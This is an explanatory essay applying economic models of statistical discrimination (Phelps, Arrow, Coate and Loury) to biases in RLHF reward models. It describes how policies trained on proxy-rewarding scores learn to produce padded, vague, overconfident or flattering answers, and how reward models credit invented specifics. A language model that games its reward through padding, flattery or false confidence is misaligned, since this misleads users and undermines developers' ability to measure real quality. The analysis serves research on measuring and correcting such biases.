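# Rational reliance on cheap proxies as a model of reward model bias

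## Reward models and the proxies they pick up

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers by predicting how people would rank them against other answers. Developers train it on the choices of raters (people, or AI models standing in for them) who pick the better of two answers to the same question. The scores then guide the training of a language model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers want the scores to track quality, such as correctness and usefulness, but nobody in the process observes quality directly. Many reward models also give credit for easily seen features, such as length or a confident tone.

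Economists have studied judgments of this kind since the early 1970s, when Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow asked when it makes sense for an employer to judge applicants by a visible trait that correlates with productivity. The same question applies to reward models, where a preference for long answers may be a defect or a reasonable use of poor information.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and AI judges by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature while leaving the rest alone as far as it can. In one example, the question is "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" and the short answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version makes the same three claims in 41 words instead of 10, adding mentions of jogging, cycling and cortisol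 and using phrases like "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". The models tested favoured the lengthened version about 60% of the time.

Nobody programmed that preference. It can come out of the ordinary training procedure, even when every step works as intended.

### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect the choices. A rater reads two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which leaves no room for a tie. Developers then usually reduce the mark to a single bit recording which answer won. This label doesn't show whether either answer was good, and both may be wrong. It also leaves out the rater's reason. A rater who chose the padded answer because it looked thorough and a rater who chose it after checking the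 claim about cortisol produce the same label.

The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word and put in a part that outputs one number. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the score of answer x to question q as

r(q, x) = w · h(q, x) + b

Here h is the long list of numbers the language model uses internally to represent the question and answer, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. Anything h encodes can affect the score, including how long the answer is, how much hedging it contains, and any information about whether it is true.

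To fit the model to the raters' choices, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a question doesn't change them. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, comparisons can therefore fix the scores for a question only up to a constant.

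Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and length is the only feature a reward model can detect. The score gap that best fits these choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With this gap, the model correctly predicts that the longer answer will win 60% of the time. But when the model ranks two answers that differ only in length, it always puts the longer one first, because the ranking ignores the size of the gap.

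A real reward model can detect much more than length. How much it rewards length then depends on how much length still improves its prediction once it has used everything else it can detect.

### From scores to answers

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, which needs no further training. A language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If the language model pads half its answers on average and the answers are otherwise equal, the 0.41-point bonus makes a padded answer win 94% of the time with N = 4.

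The more common use is to train the language model, which in this role is called the policy, to write answers that score highly. Developers hold it back with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for diverging from the starting model. Lambert explains that the penalty is needed because a policy that learns too much from one reward gets worse on material outside its training, which researchers call over-optimisation. Best-of-N also limits divergence, since it can only pick from answers the starting model writes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew up to N = 256 answers per question, at which the divergence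 cannot exceed ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 4.5.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, on which Lamparth and colleagues base their analysis. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With the length bonus of 0.41 and β = 1, the odds of the padded answer against the short one rise by a factor of 1.5, which matches the raters' 60 to 40 preference. With β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of about 58, so a starting model that wrote the two versions equally often would end up writing the padded one about 98% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in one of their experiments, but that training run stopped after 600 steps and may not have reached the ideal solution.

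Even if a reward model accurately estimates that raters slightly favor a feature, the policy trained on it can learn to produce that feature in nearly every response. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens in practice.

### The proxies that recur

Economists would call length a proxy, an easily observed feature that correlates with quality but is not itself quality. (Machine-learning papers often use the same word for the reward model as a whole.) Six proxies recur. Bharadwaj and colleagues define five of them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines several proxies, including the sixth, confidence, which it tests by putting an expression of doubt before an answer and comparing the scores.

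| Proxy | What it looks like | Why raters might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same claims in more words | Longer answers are often more complete |
| List structure | Numbered points where prose would do | Lists are quick to scan |
| Jargon | "Hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure | Technical terms suggest expertise |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims instead of a few specific ones | Broad claims are hard to prove wrong |
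| Confidence | "The answer is 12", without "I'm not entirely sure" | People who know the answer tend to hedge less |
| Agreement with the user | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" | The user may be right, and people like to hear it |

The reasons in the last column differ in kind. Length can be evidence of quality, because a writer with more to report usually writes more. Vagueness gives a rater less to check, which hides mistakes and makes the rater's already noisy measurement of quality less informative. Agreement may simply please the rater. An economic theory of sensible inference from visible traits therefore fits length much better than it fits flattery, though some proxies probably work in more than one way.

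A proxy can also lower scores. Fein and colleagues compared concise and wordy correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model scored the wordy answers higher. Several newer models, trained on data curated against a preference for length, scored them lower and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The table is incomplete, since Fein and colleagues also found reward models sensitive to the order of answer options and to the characteristic style of particular language models. The proxies also overlap, because a shorter answer has less room for hedges and so may sound more confident.

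### Two evaluators

The final score depends on two evaluators, the rater and the reward model trained on the rater's choices. Each may use proxies for quality, but for different reasons.

The obvious reason for a human rater to rely on proxies is that checking a claim takes more effort than counting paragraphs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as a moral-hazard problem, in which the rater has to do the careful work, but the company buying the labels cannot observe whether they did. Careless raters are hard to catch because there is usually no true label to compare with; two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers. Screening raters in advance does not look promising either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predict which raters will be inconsistent. In two datasets the effects were too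 small to use for screening, and inconsistency depended on the combination of rater and topic. Effort is not the only reason, though. Lambert traces over-agreement with users to human tendencies that are often left out of the labelling instructions.

A reward model's biases come from its training, not from any effort it saves by looking at length. The labels already reflect whatever the raters relied on, the network may extract some features more easily than others, and the underlying language model contributes biases of its own, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indicates.

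In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared reward models trained on the choices of two groups, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew the company's policies better. They trained a system to write grading instructions that would lead an AI judge to the same verdicts as each reward model, and then read the instructions. The instructions for the ordinary users' model favoured confident answers that accept the user's premise, and valued concrete output highly even with minor inaccuracies, while those for the experts' model penalised invented specifics. The raters seem to affect the reward model a good deal, although the two groups also saw different questions, which could explain part of the contrast.

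Wang and colleagues did roughly the reverse, drawing all their training pairs from one pool and varying the underlying language model. The reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese open model, gave higher scores to confident specifics, including invented ones. The one built on Meta's Llama favoured displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look the answer up. Both agreed with about 80% of held-out labels, which came from two stronger reward models rather than from humans who might have been tired or flattered. To equalise accuracy, Wang and colleagues gave the Qwen version far fewer pairs, 3,000 against 20,000, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Still, two reward models can be equally accurate and reward quite different things, which is hard to explain if a reward model only reproduces its raters' preferences.

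Sodhi and colleagues describe how the biases of human evaluators and reward models can compound each other. A person may reasonably prefer a confident, helpful-looking answer, and the reward model can then over-reward that style where the content is speculative.

### What counts as a mistake

The complaint that reward models are "biased toward length" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

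Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature helps determine whether the data warrants any reliance on the proxy. They call a feature spurious if expected quality no longer varies with it once the question and the other listed features are known. By this definition, length is relevant when longer answers are more complete in some way that the other features miss. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the set of answers and on which other features are listed. Comparisons alone are not always enough to determine this, because they record which answers raters chose rather than how good the answers were.

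If some reliance on a proxy is warranted, a learner over-relies on it when it gives the proxy more than the optimal weight, which is the weight a statistically ideal predictor would give it with the same data. Pairs like the two exercise answers cannot establish over-reliance on their own. A judge who could see perfectly that both answers make the same claims would have no use for length, but a judge who can assess content only roughly might still do best over many pairs by leaning toward the longer answer. That judge would get this pair wrong without having made an error of method. Comparing reward models with human raters, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do, shows whether the two differ, but not whether either is close to the optimal weight.

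Finally, relying on a proxy may stop being acceptable once a policy optimises the scores, because a weight that is optimal for the answers in the training data can be bad for the answers the policy then produces. For example, long answers in the data may have been long because their writers had more to say. After training, answers may be long because length raises the score, and then the correlation that justified the weight is gone. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between the answers developers use to evaluate a reward model and the answers the policy later produces.

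### Three literatures

Economics has the most developed answer to how much weight a proxy should get, in its work on statistical discrimination. The term means treating individuals differently because a visible trait predicts something relevant that is hard to observe. Law has dealt with when using a proxy is acceptable. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a court can reject a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group without enough justification, even if nobody intended harm. Machine-learning researchers have done most of the measuring. The three literatures developed largely separately, and work that connects them has mostly been about algorithms that judge people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) connects Phelps's and Arrow's models to research on such algorithms, and *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes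 legal scholars and computer scientists working together on disparate impact.

No published paper appears to apply Phelps's or Arrow's model to reward models, though several come close. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into reward-model training, but it targets demographic bias rather than bias toward features of the answer, such as length. Wang and colleagues give the closest economic account. They treat the policy as a firm and the reward model as its regulator, and use "rent" for the part of the score that true quality doesn't justify. Their theory draws on the economics of regulation and deterrence, so it deals mainly with how the firm responds to the regulator's existing biases, and less with whether those biases were reasonable in the first place.

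Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a method from hiring research, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They had language models choose between products, and between scientific papers, from descriptions written by a person or by an AI. The models mostly chose the items with AI-written descriptions. Human judges tended to prefer the products with human-written descriptions, which Laurito and colleagues take as a sign of bias in the models. For papers, the human judges' choices did not rule out that the AI-written abstracts were better. The study tested language models acting as buyers and reviewers, not reward models, but Phelps's model addresses the same difficulty that arose with the papers, which is that observing a preference for a visible trait doesn't reveal whether the trait carries information.

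## How much weight a proxy deserves in Phelps's model

In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) explained his theory with a traveller in a strange town who has to choose between eating at the hotel and eating somewhere else. Investigating the restaurants takes effort, so the traveller makes it a rule to eat elsewhere. The hotel would sometimes have served the better meal, but the rule is still rational if investigating takes enough effort and the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time.

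Phelps had in mind employers who don't dislike any group but expect one group of applicants to be less qualified on average. They can't cheaply learn more about each applicant, so they use skin colour or sex, but only as a proxy for the information they lack. Usually they do know something about each applicant, such as a test score, and have to combine it with what they expect of the group.

### The formula

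Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, give the model in its usual modern form. Each applicant has a quality q that the employer can't see. Within a group, quality has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The employer sees a reading θ, such as a test score, which equals quality plus a random error:

θ = q + ε

The error averages zero, has variance σε² and is unrelated to quality. The employer's best estimate of quality is a weighted average of the reading and the group mean:

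estimate = γθ + (1 − γ)μ, where γ = σ² / (σ² + σε²)

γ is the weight on the reading that minimizes the employer's average squared error. If the employer puts weight w on the reading and 1 − w on the group mean, the estimate misses true quality by wε − (1 − w)(q − μ), and the average squared error is w²σε² + (1 − w)²σ². Raising w lets in more of the test's noise but keeps more of what distinguishes the applicant from the group.

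Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that γ is what test theorists call reliability, the squared correlation between the reading and quality. A perfect reading has a γ of 1, so the group mean gets no weight, while a reading that is pure noise has a γ of 0, so everyone in the group gets the same estimate.

Now take two applicants with the same reading, from groups with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variances. The γθ terms cancel, so the two estimates differ by

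(1 − γ)(μ₁ − μ₀)

An ideal employer would give group membership that much weight. Phelps takes the difference between the group means as given, whereas Arrow asks how employers' beliefs could create it.

Suppose the group means are 1 and 0, quality has variance 1 in both groups, the test error also has variance 1, and both applicants score 2. Then γ is 0.5 and the estimates are 1.5 and 1.0. If the employer instead averages four such tests with independent errors, the error variance drops to 0.25 and γ rises to 0.8. If both applicants again average 2, the estimates become 1.8 and 1.6. Better measurement shrinks the gap between the estimates from 0.5 to 0.2, although the group means still differ by 1.

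Better measurement also reduces the accuracy an employer loses by ignoring group membership. Such an employer has to treat all applicants as one pool. If the groups are the same size and the employer uses the best straight-line formula for the pool, the average squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.56 with one test, but only from 0.20 to 0.21 with four. Phelps mentions the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned players behind an opaque screen. An audition is presumably an accurate measure of how well someone plays, so the orchestra probably lost little accuracy by using the screen.

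### When one group is harder to measure

A test may also measure one group less reliably than another, even if both have the same average quality. Phelps gave this possibility only a short paragraph, but most of the later theory builds on it.

Suppose both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, and γ is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other. At a test score of 2, the estimates are 1.6 and 1.0, so high scorers in the less reliably measured group lose. At a score of −2, the estimates are −1.6 and −1.0, so low scorers in that group gain. The employer trusts that group's scores less and so keeps its estimates closer to the mean. The gains and losses cancel across the whole group.

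They stop cancelling when the employer hires only from the top, as Aigner and Cain showed. In the example, 13% of the well-measured group have an estimate above 1, against 8% of the other group. Above 2, the shares are 1.3% and 0.2%. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 proof by Cornell and Welch that, as the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the better-measured group fills every job approaches one.

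*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* gives a starker example with a pass-or-fail test. Half the men and half the women are qualified. Among those who pass, 80% of the men are qualified but only 60% of the women, because the test is noisier for women. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 from an unqualified one, so hiring someone is worthwhile only if they are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. The employer therefore hires every man who passes and no women.

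Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, trace such results to the statistician David Blackwell's theorem about when one source of information is more useful than another. They argue that statistical discrimination is inevitable when readings are more informative for one group than another, in the sense that there is always some way of using the readings that treats the groups differently on average.

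### Aigner and Cain's objections

Aigner and Cain thought Phelps's basic model explained much less than the title of his paper suggested. They defined economic discrimination between groups as average pay that is out of proportion to average productivity. Phelps's employers pay each worker's estimated productivity, γθ + (1 − γ)μ, which averages to μ across a group. The group with mean 1 therefore earns 1 on average, and the group with mean 0 earns 0. By their definition, requiring equal pay for equal test scores would introduce discrimination against the more productive group.

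Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, separates this group-level idea of discrimination from an individual-level one, which compares two people with the same reading. Aigner and Cain's argument doesn't answer the individual-level complaint, which also applies to people with the same true quality. If two workers, one from each group in the first example, both have a true quality of 2, they earn 1.5 and 1.0 on average with one test. The second worker earns half a point less because of how productive other people are. Aigner and Cain derived this result themselves and called it "profoundly disturbing", but added that the inequality should decline as employers learn more. Phelps didn't claim to know how much discrimination is statistical, and he wrote that statistical discrimination is no less damaging to its victims.

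The individual-level version matters more for reward models because training a policy raises or lowers the probability of individual answers. A reward model could score long and short answers correctly on average and still rank many pairs wrongly.

Aigner and Cain also rejected some economists' reading of Phelps as describing employers who wrongly believe that a group is less able. They argued that an employer who overestimates white workers will overpay them and should lose business to employers who judge better. They found such mistakes even less plausible than prejudice as a lasting cause of unequal pay, because a prejudiced employer gets some satisfaction in return for the extra pay.

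That argument depends on employers finding out when they are wrong, or going out of business if they don't. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reply that many decisions produce little or no feedback, so mistaken beliefs can persist. An employer who never hires from a group, for example, doesn't learn how its members would have performed.

### Accurate beliefs, mistaken beliefs and tastes

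In Gary Becker's theory of discrimination, published in 1957, some employers dislike hiring from a group and will give up profit to avoid it, even when they face no uncertainty. The standard criticism, which Onuchic credits to Arrow, is that employers without the dislike should earn more and eventually take over the market. In later models, discrimination can survive this competition because job search is slow. If some employers refuse to hire a group, its members have fewer options and accept lower wages, so even unprejudiced employers can offer them less.

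Bohren and colleagues put accurate beliefs, inaccurate beliefs and tastes into one model. Theirs is about hiring thresholds, but the idea carries over to the gap between two applicants with the same reading:

gap = (1 − γ)(μ₁ − μ₀ + m) + t

Here m is how much the employer overestimates the difference between the group means, and t is the value the employer places on group membership for its own sake. Employers can also be wrong about γ, but this version leaves that out. Many combinations of m and t produce the same gap, so someone who observes only the gap can't recover its parts.

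The parts call for different remedies. More accurate readings shrink every term multiplied by 1 − γ, whether the belief is right or wrong. Correct information about the groups removes m but not the accurate part. Neither changes t. According to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), economists have long understood that competition weakens taste-based discrimination, but they know less about how to reduce statistical discrimination, other than by providing better information.

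Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment to show how easily researchers can confuse these causes. They recruited 589 people to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions and 577 others to act as employers. The employers saw profiles listing each worker's nationality, sex, age and details such as a preference for tea or coffee, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. They earned one cent for each question a hired worker had answered correctly.

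On average, the employers offered Indian workers 2.1 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly. A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans. But the employers told Bohren and colleagues that they expected Indians to answer 2.7 more questions correctly than Americans. This mistaken belief was more than large enough to explain the gap in offers. When the researchers told employers the true averages, the gap fell by about half.

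Correct information can also widen a gap. The employers offered women about 1 cent less than men, although the women had answered 3.3 fewer questions correctly on average. After the employers learned the true averages, the gap in offers grew by 0.6 to 1.0 cents, depending on the statistical controls. Likewise, an evaluator that underestimates how much better long answers are would reward length more after being corrected.

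Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, that tested for discrimination. Only seven of them tested whether beliefs were accurate.

Asking about beliefs is one way to separate mistakes from tastes. Another is to vary the number of readings, such as by showing an employer five customer reviews of a worker instead of one. Bohren and colleagues prove that this reveals the employer's tastes, though it can't show whether the employer's beliefs are accurate. The extra readings have to be of the same kind. Adding a school test score to an education record doesn't work, because the employer may think each is more reliable for a different group.

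This method is useful for reward models because we can't get reliable reports from them of the quality they predict for long answers. If a model's bonus for length stays the same no matter how clear an answer's quality is, the bonus behaves like a taste for length, whatever its origin.

### From applicants to answers

When the model is applied to answers, the two groups are long and short answers to the same question, and the reading is a rater's fact-check. If the fact-check's error varies as much as quality does among answers of the same length, γ is 0.5, and the optimal bonus for length is half the average difference in quality between the groups. Since length is a matter of degree, the bonus can also be a rate. If average quality rises by b for every extra hundred words and nothing else changes, the optimal weight is (1 − γ)b per hundred words.

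An ideal rater will then often prefer the longer of two equally good answers. With the numbers from the first example, where the means differ by 1, the rater prefers the longer answer 76% of the time after checking each answer once and 64% of the time after checking each four times.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a 60% preference for lengthened answers. An ideal evaluator with one check per answer would show the same preference if long answers were, on average, only about a third of a standard deviation better than short ones. The figure is therefore compatible with optimal weighting, but it would be too high to be optimal if long answers had a smaller advantage or if the models could judge content more precisely.

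How much better longer answers are depends on where the answers come from. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a collection of outputs constructed at different levels of quality, the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the pairs that people compared, but the human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer output would have been more accurate than the judges, so an ideal evaluator would rely almost entirely on length in that collection. In a collection of deliberately padded answers, the same evaluator would give length no weight. An evaluator that doesn't know which kind of collection it faces would have to give length an intermediate weight.

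Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data generally. Length therefore helps predict the label, but it is weaker evidence of quality, since raters may have chosen some of those answers for their length.

A reward model predicts raters' choices, so anything that influenced those choices is useful for predicting them. If raters simply enjoy long answers, length helps predict their labels. A reward model that learns this is practicing accurate statistical discrimination and has no taste for length of its own. Improving its ability to check facts wouldn't remove this part of the length bonus, because the raters' taste would still help predict their choices.

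Aigner and Cain's argument about mistakes has a similar limit. Training penalises a reward model for weights that predict badly, roughly as competition penalises an employer. But training corrects only mistakes about the labels, so a reward model can pass every test on held-out labels and still be wrong about quality.

Vague answers are a natural case of unequal reliability because they give a rater less to check. An ideal rater would give a vague answer less credit for passing a check and less blame for failing it. This would help weak vague answers and hurt strong ones, but vague answers would get no bonus on average if they were as good as specific ones. Unequal reliability therefore can't explain why a rater who properly allows for it would generally prefer vague answers.

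A rater who takes every reading at face value doesn't correct for noise, and noisier readings produce more high scores by chance. In the example with γ at 0.8 and 0.5, 7.9% of the poorly measured group have a raw reading above 2, against 3.7% of the well-measured group. Best-of-N selection on raw readings would pick too many vague answers for this reason alone. Vagueness might also raise all the readings of vague answers by hiding mistakes. Aigner and Cain note that a constant error like this does no harm if the employer knows about it and subtracts it, but a rater may not know about it.

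### Three predictions

If a rater or a reward model uses a proxy the way Phelps's employer does, three things should hold:

1. Reliance on the proxy rises with its predictive value.
2. Reliance falls as measurements of quality get better.
3. Reliance is zero when the proxy adds nothing to the other available information.

To test whether reliance on length rises with its predictive value, an experimenter should vary the average quality gap between long and short answers while keeping the readings equally reliable. More reliable readings would lower the predictive value of length even if that gap stayed the same. Testing a reward model also requires labels that track quality. If the labels are biased toward long answers, the model may keep relying heavily on length however well it can judge the content.

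The prediction of zero reliance is the best test for a fixed preference. Suppose a network gives length a constant bonus on top of the optimal weight, perhaps because length is easy to extract. Its reliance on length would still rise and fall as predicted, but would never reach zero. A little reliance in one training run isn't enough to show a fixed preference, because a learner with limited data will find some chance correlations. The reliance has to be in the same direction across many runs. The proxy must also be uninformative about reliability, since an ideal evaluator would otherwise still use it to decide how far to trust a reading.

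A learner could satisfy all three predictions and still rely too much on length. If it always gave length twice the optimal weight, it would respond in the right direction to every change, and it would ignore length when length was useless, because twice zero is zero. To detect this error, researchers need an experiment in which they know the group means and the reliability of the readings, so that they can compare the learner's weight with the one the formula gives.

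## Costly checking and self-confirming beliefs in Arrow's model

Arrow showed in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) how employers' beliefs could create the difference in average quality that Phelps takes as given, even between groups that start out identical. If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, they offer its members less. Fewer of them then find it worthwhile to acquire skills, which confirms the employers' expectation.

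Fang and Moro list three conditions that the theory needs. Employers can see a worker's group at no cost. They have to pay to find out how productive the worker is, since otherwise they would have no reason to consider the worker's group. They also already have some belief about how productive each group is.

In Arrow's version, a firm pays a fee r to learn whether a worker is skilled. If a share π of the group is skilled, the firm has to test 1/π workers on average to find one. Competition drives profits to zero, so a skilled worker earns

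wage = value of skilled work − r/π

Suppose skilled work is worth 10, unskilled work pays 4 and the test costs 1. In a group where 80% are skilled, the skilled wage is 8.75, so acquiring the skill raises a worker's pay by 4.75. In a group where 20% are skilled, the skilled wage is 5, so the skill raises pay by only 1. Suppose also that in both groups 80% of people could learn the skill at a cost below 4.75, but only 20% could learn it for less than 1. The beliefs that 80% of one group and 20% of the other are skilled are then both correct, although the groups have the same abilities.

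Fang and Moro point out a gap in this version. An unskilled worker who takes a skilled job gets a wage of zero once the firm tests them, so unskilled workers shouldn't accept such jobs, and the firm would have nobody to screen out. Later models fixed this gap.

### Raters and reward models under Arrow's conditions

Human raters meet the conditions of Arrow's model fairly well. They can see length and list formatting at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice that it is vague, and checking a claim about cortisol takes minutes. Raters also bring expectations about long answers, from their own reading or from the labelling instructions. The main difference is that Arrow's employers lose money on a bad hire, whereas a rater who picks the worse answer usually loses nothing. Raters may therefore check less than the developer wants, the moral-hazard problem that *How Humans Help LLMs*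 describes.

The fit with a reward model is looser, mainly because of the second condition. A network saves no computation by relying on length, since it runs the same number of steps on an answer whether its weights respond to length or to factual errors. Its accuracy is limited by what it learned to detect in training and what a network of its size can compute in one pass. In this respect it resembles Phelps's employer, who has a noisy test and can't buy a better one. The developer can pay for more accuracy, though, with a larger network, more labels, or an AI judge that writes out its checks before giving a verdict.

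The weight a reward model gives to length works like a belief about long answers. However, Arrow's employers hold beliefs that match what they observe, whereas a reward model's weights usually stay fixed while a policy trains on its scores. The weights can still reflect answers that the policy no longer writes, until developers collect new labels and retrain. Arrow's theory therefore applies more to the whole cycle, in which a policy adapts to the scores and raters then judge the new answers, than to a reward model alone.

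### How identical groups end up apart

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) turns Arrow's idea into a model where workers in the same job earn the same pay, but employers decide who gets the better job. All workers want that job, whether or not they are qualified. They can become qualified by making an investment, such as working hard at school, which is harder for some people than for others. Employers see each worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker made the investment.

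In a numerical version of one of Coate and Loury's examples, workers take a test that they can pass, fail or get an unclear result on. Qualified workers pass 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60% of the time. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, so 80% of workers qualify if doing so brings a gain of 0.8. Promoting a qualified worker earns the employer 1 and promoting an unqualified one loses 3, so the employer wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is qualified before promoting them.

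Employers always promote workers who pass and never promote workers who fail. When the result is unclear, their decision depends on what they believe about the worker's group.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe is qualified | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is qualified | 92% | 67% |
| Do employers promote on an unclear result? | Yes | No |
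| Chance of promotion if qualified | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion if unqualified | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from qualifying | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share that actually qualifies | 80% | 40% |

The last row matches the first, so employers never see evidence against their beliefs. Someone who looked only at the results might wrongly conclude that group B is naturally less able.

In this model, everyone would be at least as well off if group B reached the 80% outcome. Group B's members would get more of the better jobs, and employers would have more qualified workers to choose from. But no single employer can bring this about. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's lower standard hardly affects their decision to invest.

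The model doesn't determine which group ends up with the worse outcome, and Fang and Moro note that most theories of this kind leave that to be explained by history. Long and short answers, by contrast, may differ in quality from the start. If so, a self-confirming belief could only preserve or enlarge a gap that already had another cause.

### Quotas that end a stereotype, and quotas that preserve it

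The most direct remedy would be to require employers to treat workers with equal test results equally. Coate and Loury set this aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw about each worker. They instead study a quota that requires employers to promote the same share of each group.

In the example, employers promote 84% of group W: the 80% who are qualified and a fifth of the rest. To reach 84% in group B, they have to promote everyone with an unclear result and many workers who fail. If group W makes up more than about 81% of the workforce, employers prefer this to turning away promising workers from group W.

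Qualifying now makes less difference to members of group B, because they have a good chance of promotion without it. Employers who still believe that 40% of group B is qualified have to promote two-thirds of those who fail. Under that policy, only 27% of the group qualifies. Employers then have to promote even more of those who fail, and the share qualifying drops to 22% and settles at 20%. The groups have equal shares of the better jobs, but the qualified share of group B is half what it was before the quota. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the government lifted the quota, employers would go back to promoting group B workers only if they pass.

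Under the quota, 80% of both groups could also qualify, but this outcome is unstable. If employers become slightly more pessimistic about group B, the same process lowers its qualification rate to 20%.

With other numbers, the quota works as intended. Suppose the better job is worth only 0.5 to workers, and employers lose 1 instead of 3 on a bad promotion. Without a quota, 40% of group W and 20% of group B qualify. Employers promote 52% of group W, so the quota is much easier to meet. At first, they have to promote only a quarter of the workers in group B who fail. Group B also gains because employers now accept unclear results from its workers. The share of group B that qualifies rises from 20% to 30%, then 34%, and approaches 40%. Once it reaches 30%, employers would accept unclear results from group B voluntarily, so the government could drop the quota.

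Coate and Loury's rough rule is that a quota ends a stereotype if the test reveals little about who invested, or if the average worker would lose by investing even under the strongest possible incentives. The second example meets the latter condition, because the average cost of qualifying is 0.5 and the gain is never more than 0.4.

The patronizing outcome may be less likely in practice than in theory. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome in a laboratory, but not the patronizing one. Participants invested more than the theory predicted, which the researchers attribute to the appeal of a guaranteed reward. But Coate and Loury hold wages fixed. When firms compete over wages, as in a model by Moro and Norman that Fang and Moro describe, a quota can leave the group it is meant to help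 worse off.

A developer could impose something like a quota on a reward model by requiring short answers to win half of all comparisons. If the developer met this target with training data in which weak short answers win, the policy would gain little extra reward by making its short answers good. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested may have a problem of this kind, since they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

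### Paying for attention

Coate and Loury's employers get their test results for free, but the employer in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) must pay for information. The employer has to promote either Michael or Wendy. In the numerical example, a worker who makes an effort is productive 80% of the time, compared with 60% for one who doesn't. The employer can investigate the two workers in any way, at a cost proportional to how much the investigation reduces uncertainty.

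Suppose the employer expects Michael to make an effort and Wendy not to. The employer's best plan is to promote Michael 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% of the time when they are equally productive, and 9% of the time when Wendy is more productive. The employer looks mainly for signs that Wendy is better, and makes little attempt to distinguish cases where Michael is better from cases where they are equal. This saves attention and only slightly lowers the promoted worker's average productivity, to 0.90 from the 0.92 it would be if checking took no attention.

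The plan also affects the two workers' incentives. Effort raises Michael's chance of promotion by 9.8 percentage points, but Wendy's by only 6.5. If each worker finds effort worthwhile only when it raises that chance by more than 7 points, Michael makes the effort and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected.

A lower price of attention doesn't always help Wendy. In Echenique and Li's equations, with the example's cost of effort, the unequal outcome is possible only when the price of attention is between about 0.23 and 0.48. At 0.6, the employer investigates so little that neither worker makes an effort, and the employer treats them alike. At 0.3, the price in the example, the unequal outcome is possible, but there is also an equal one in which both workers make an effort. At 0.2, only that equal outcome remains. Lowering the price can therefore create a gap between the workers before removing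 it. This can't happen in Phelps's model, because the group means stay fixed however well the employer measures.

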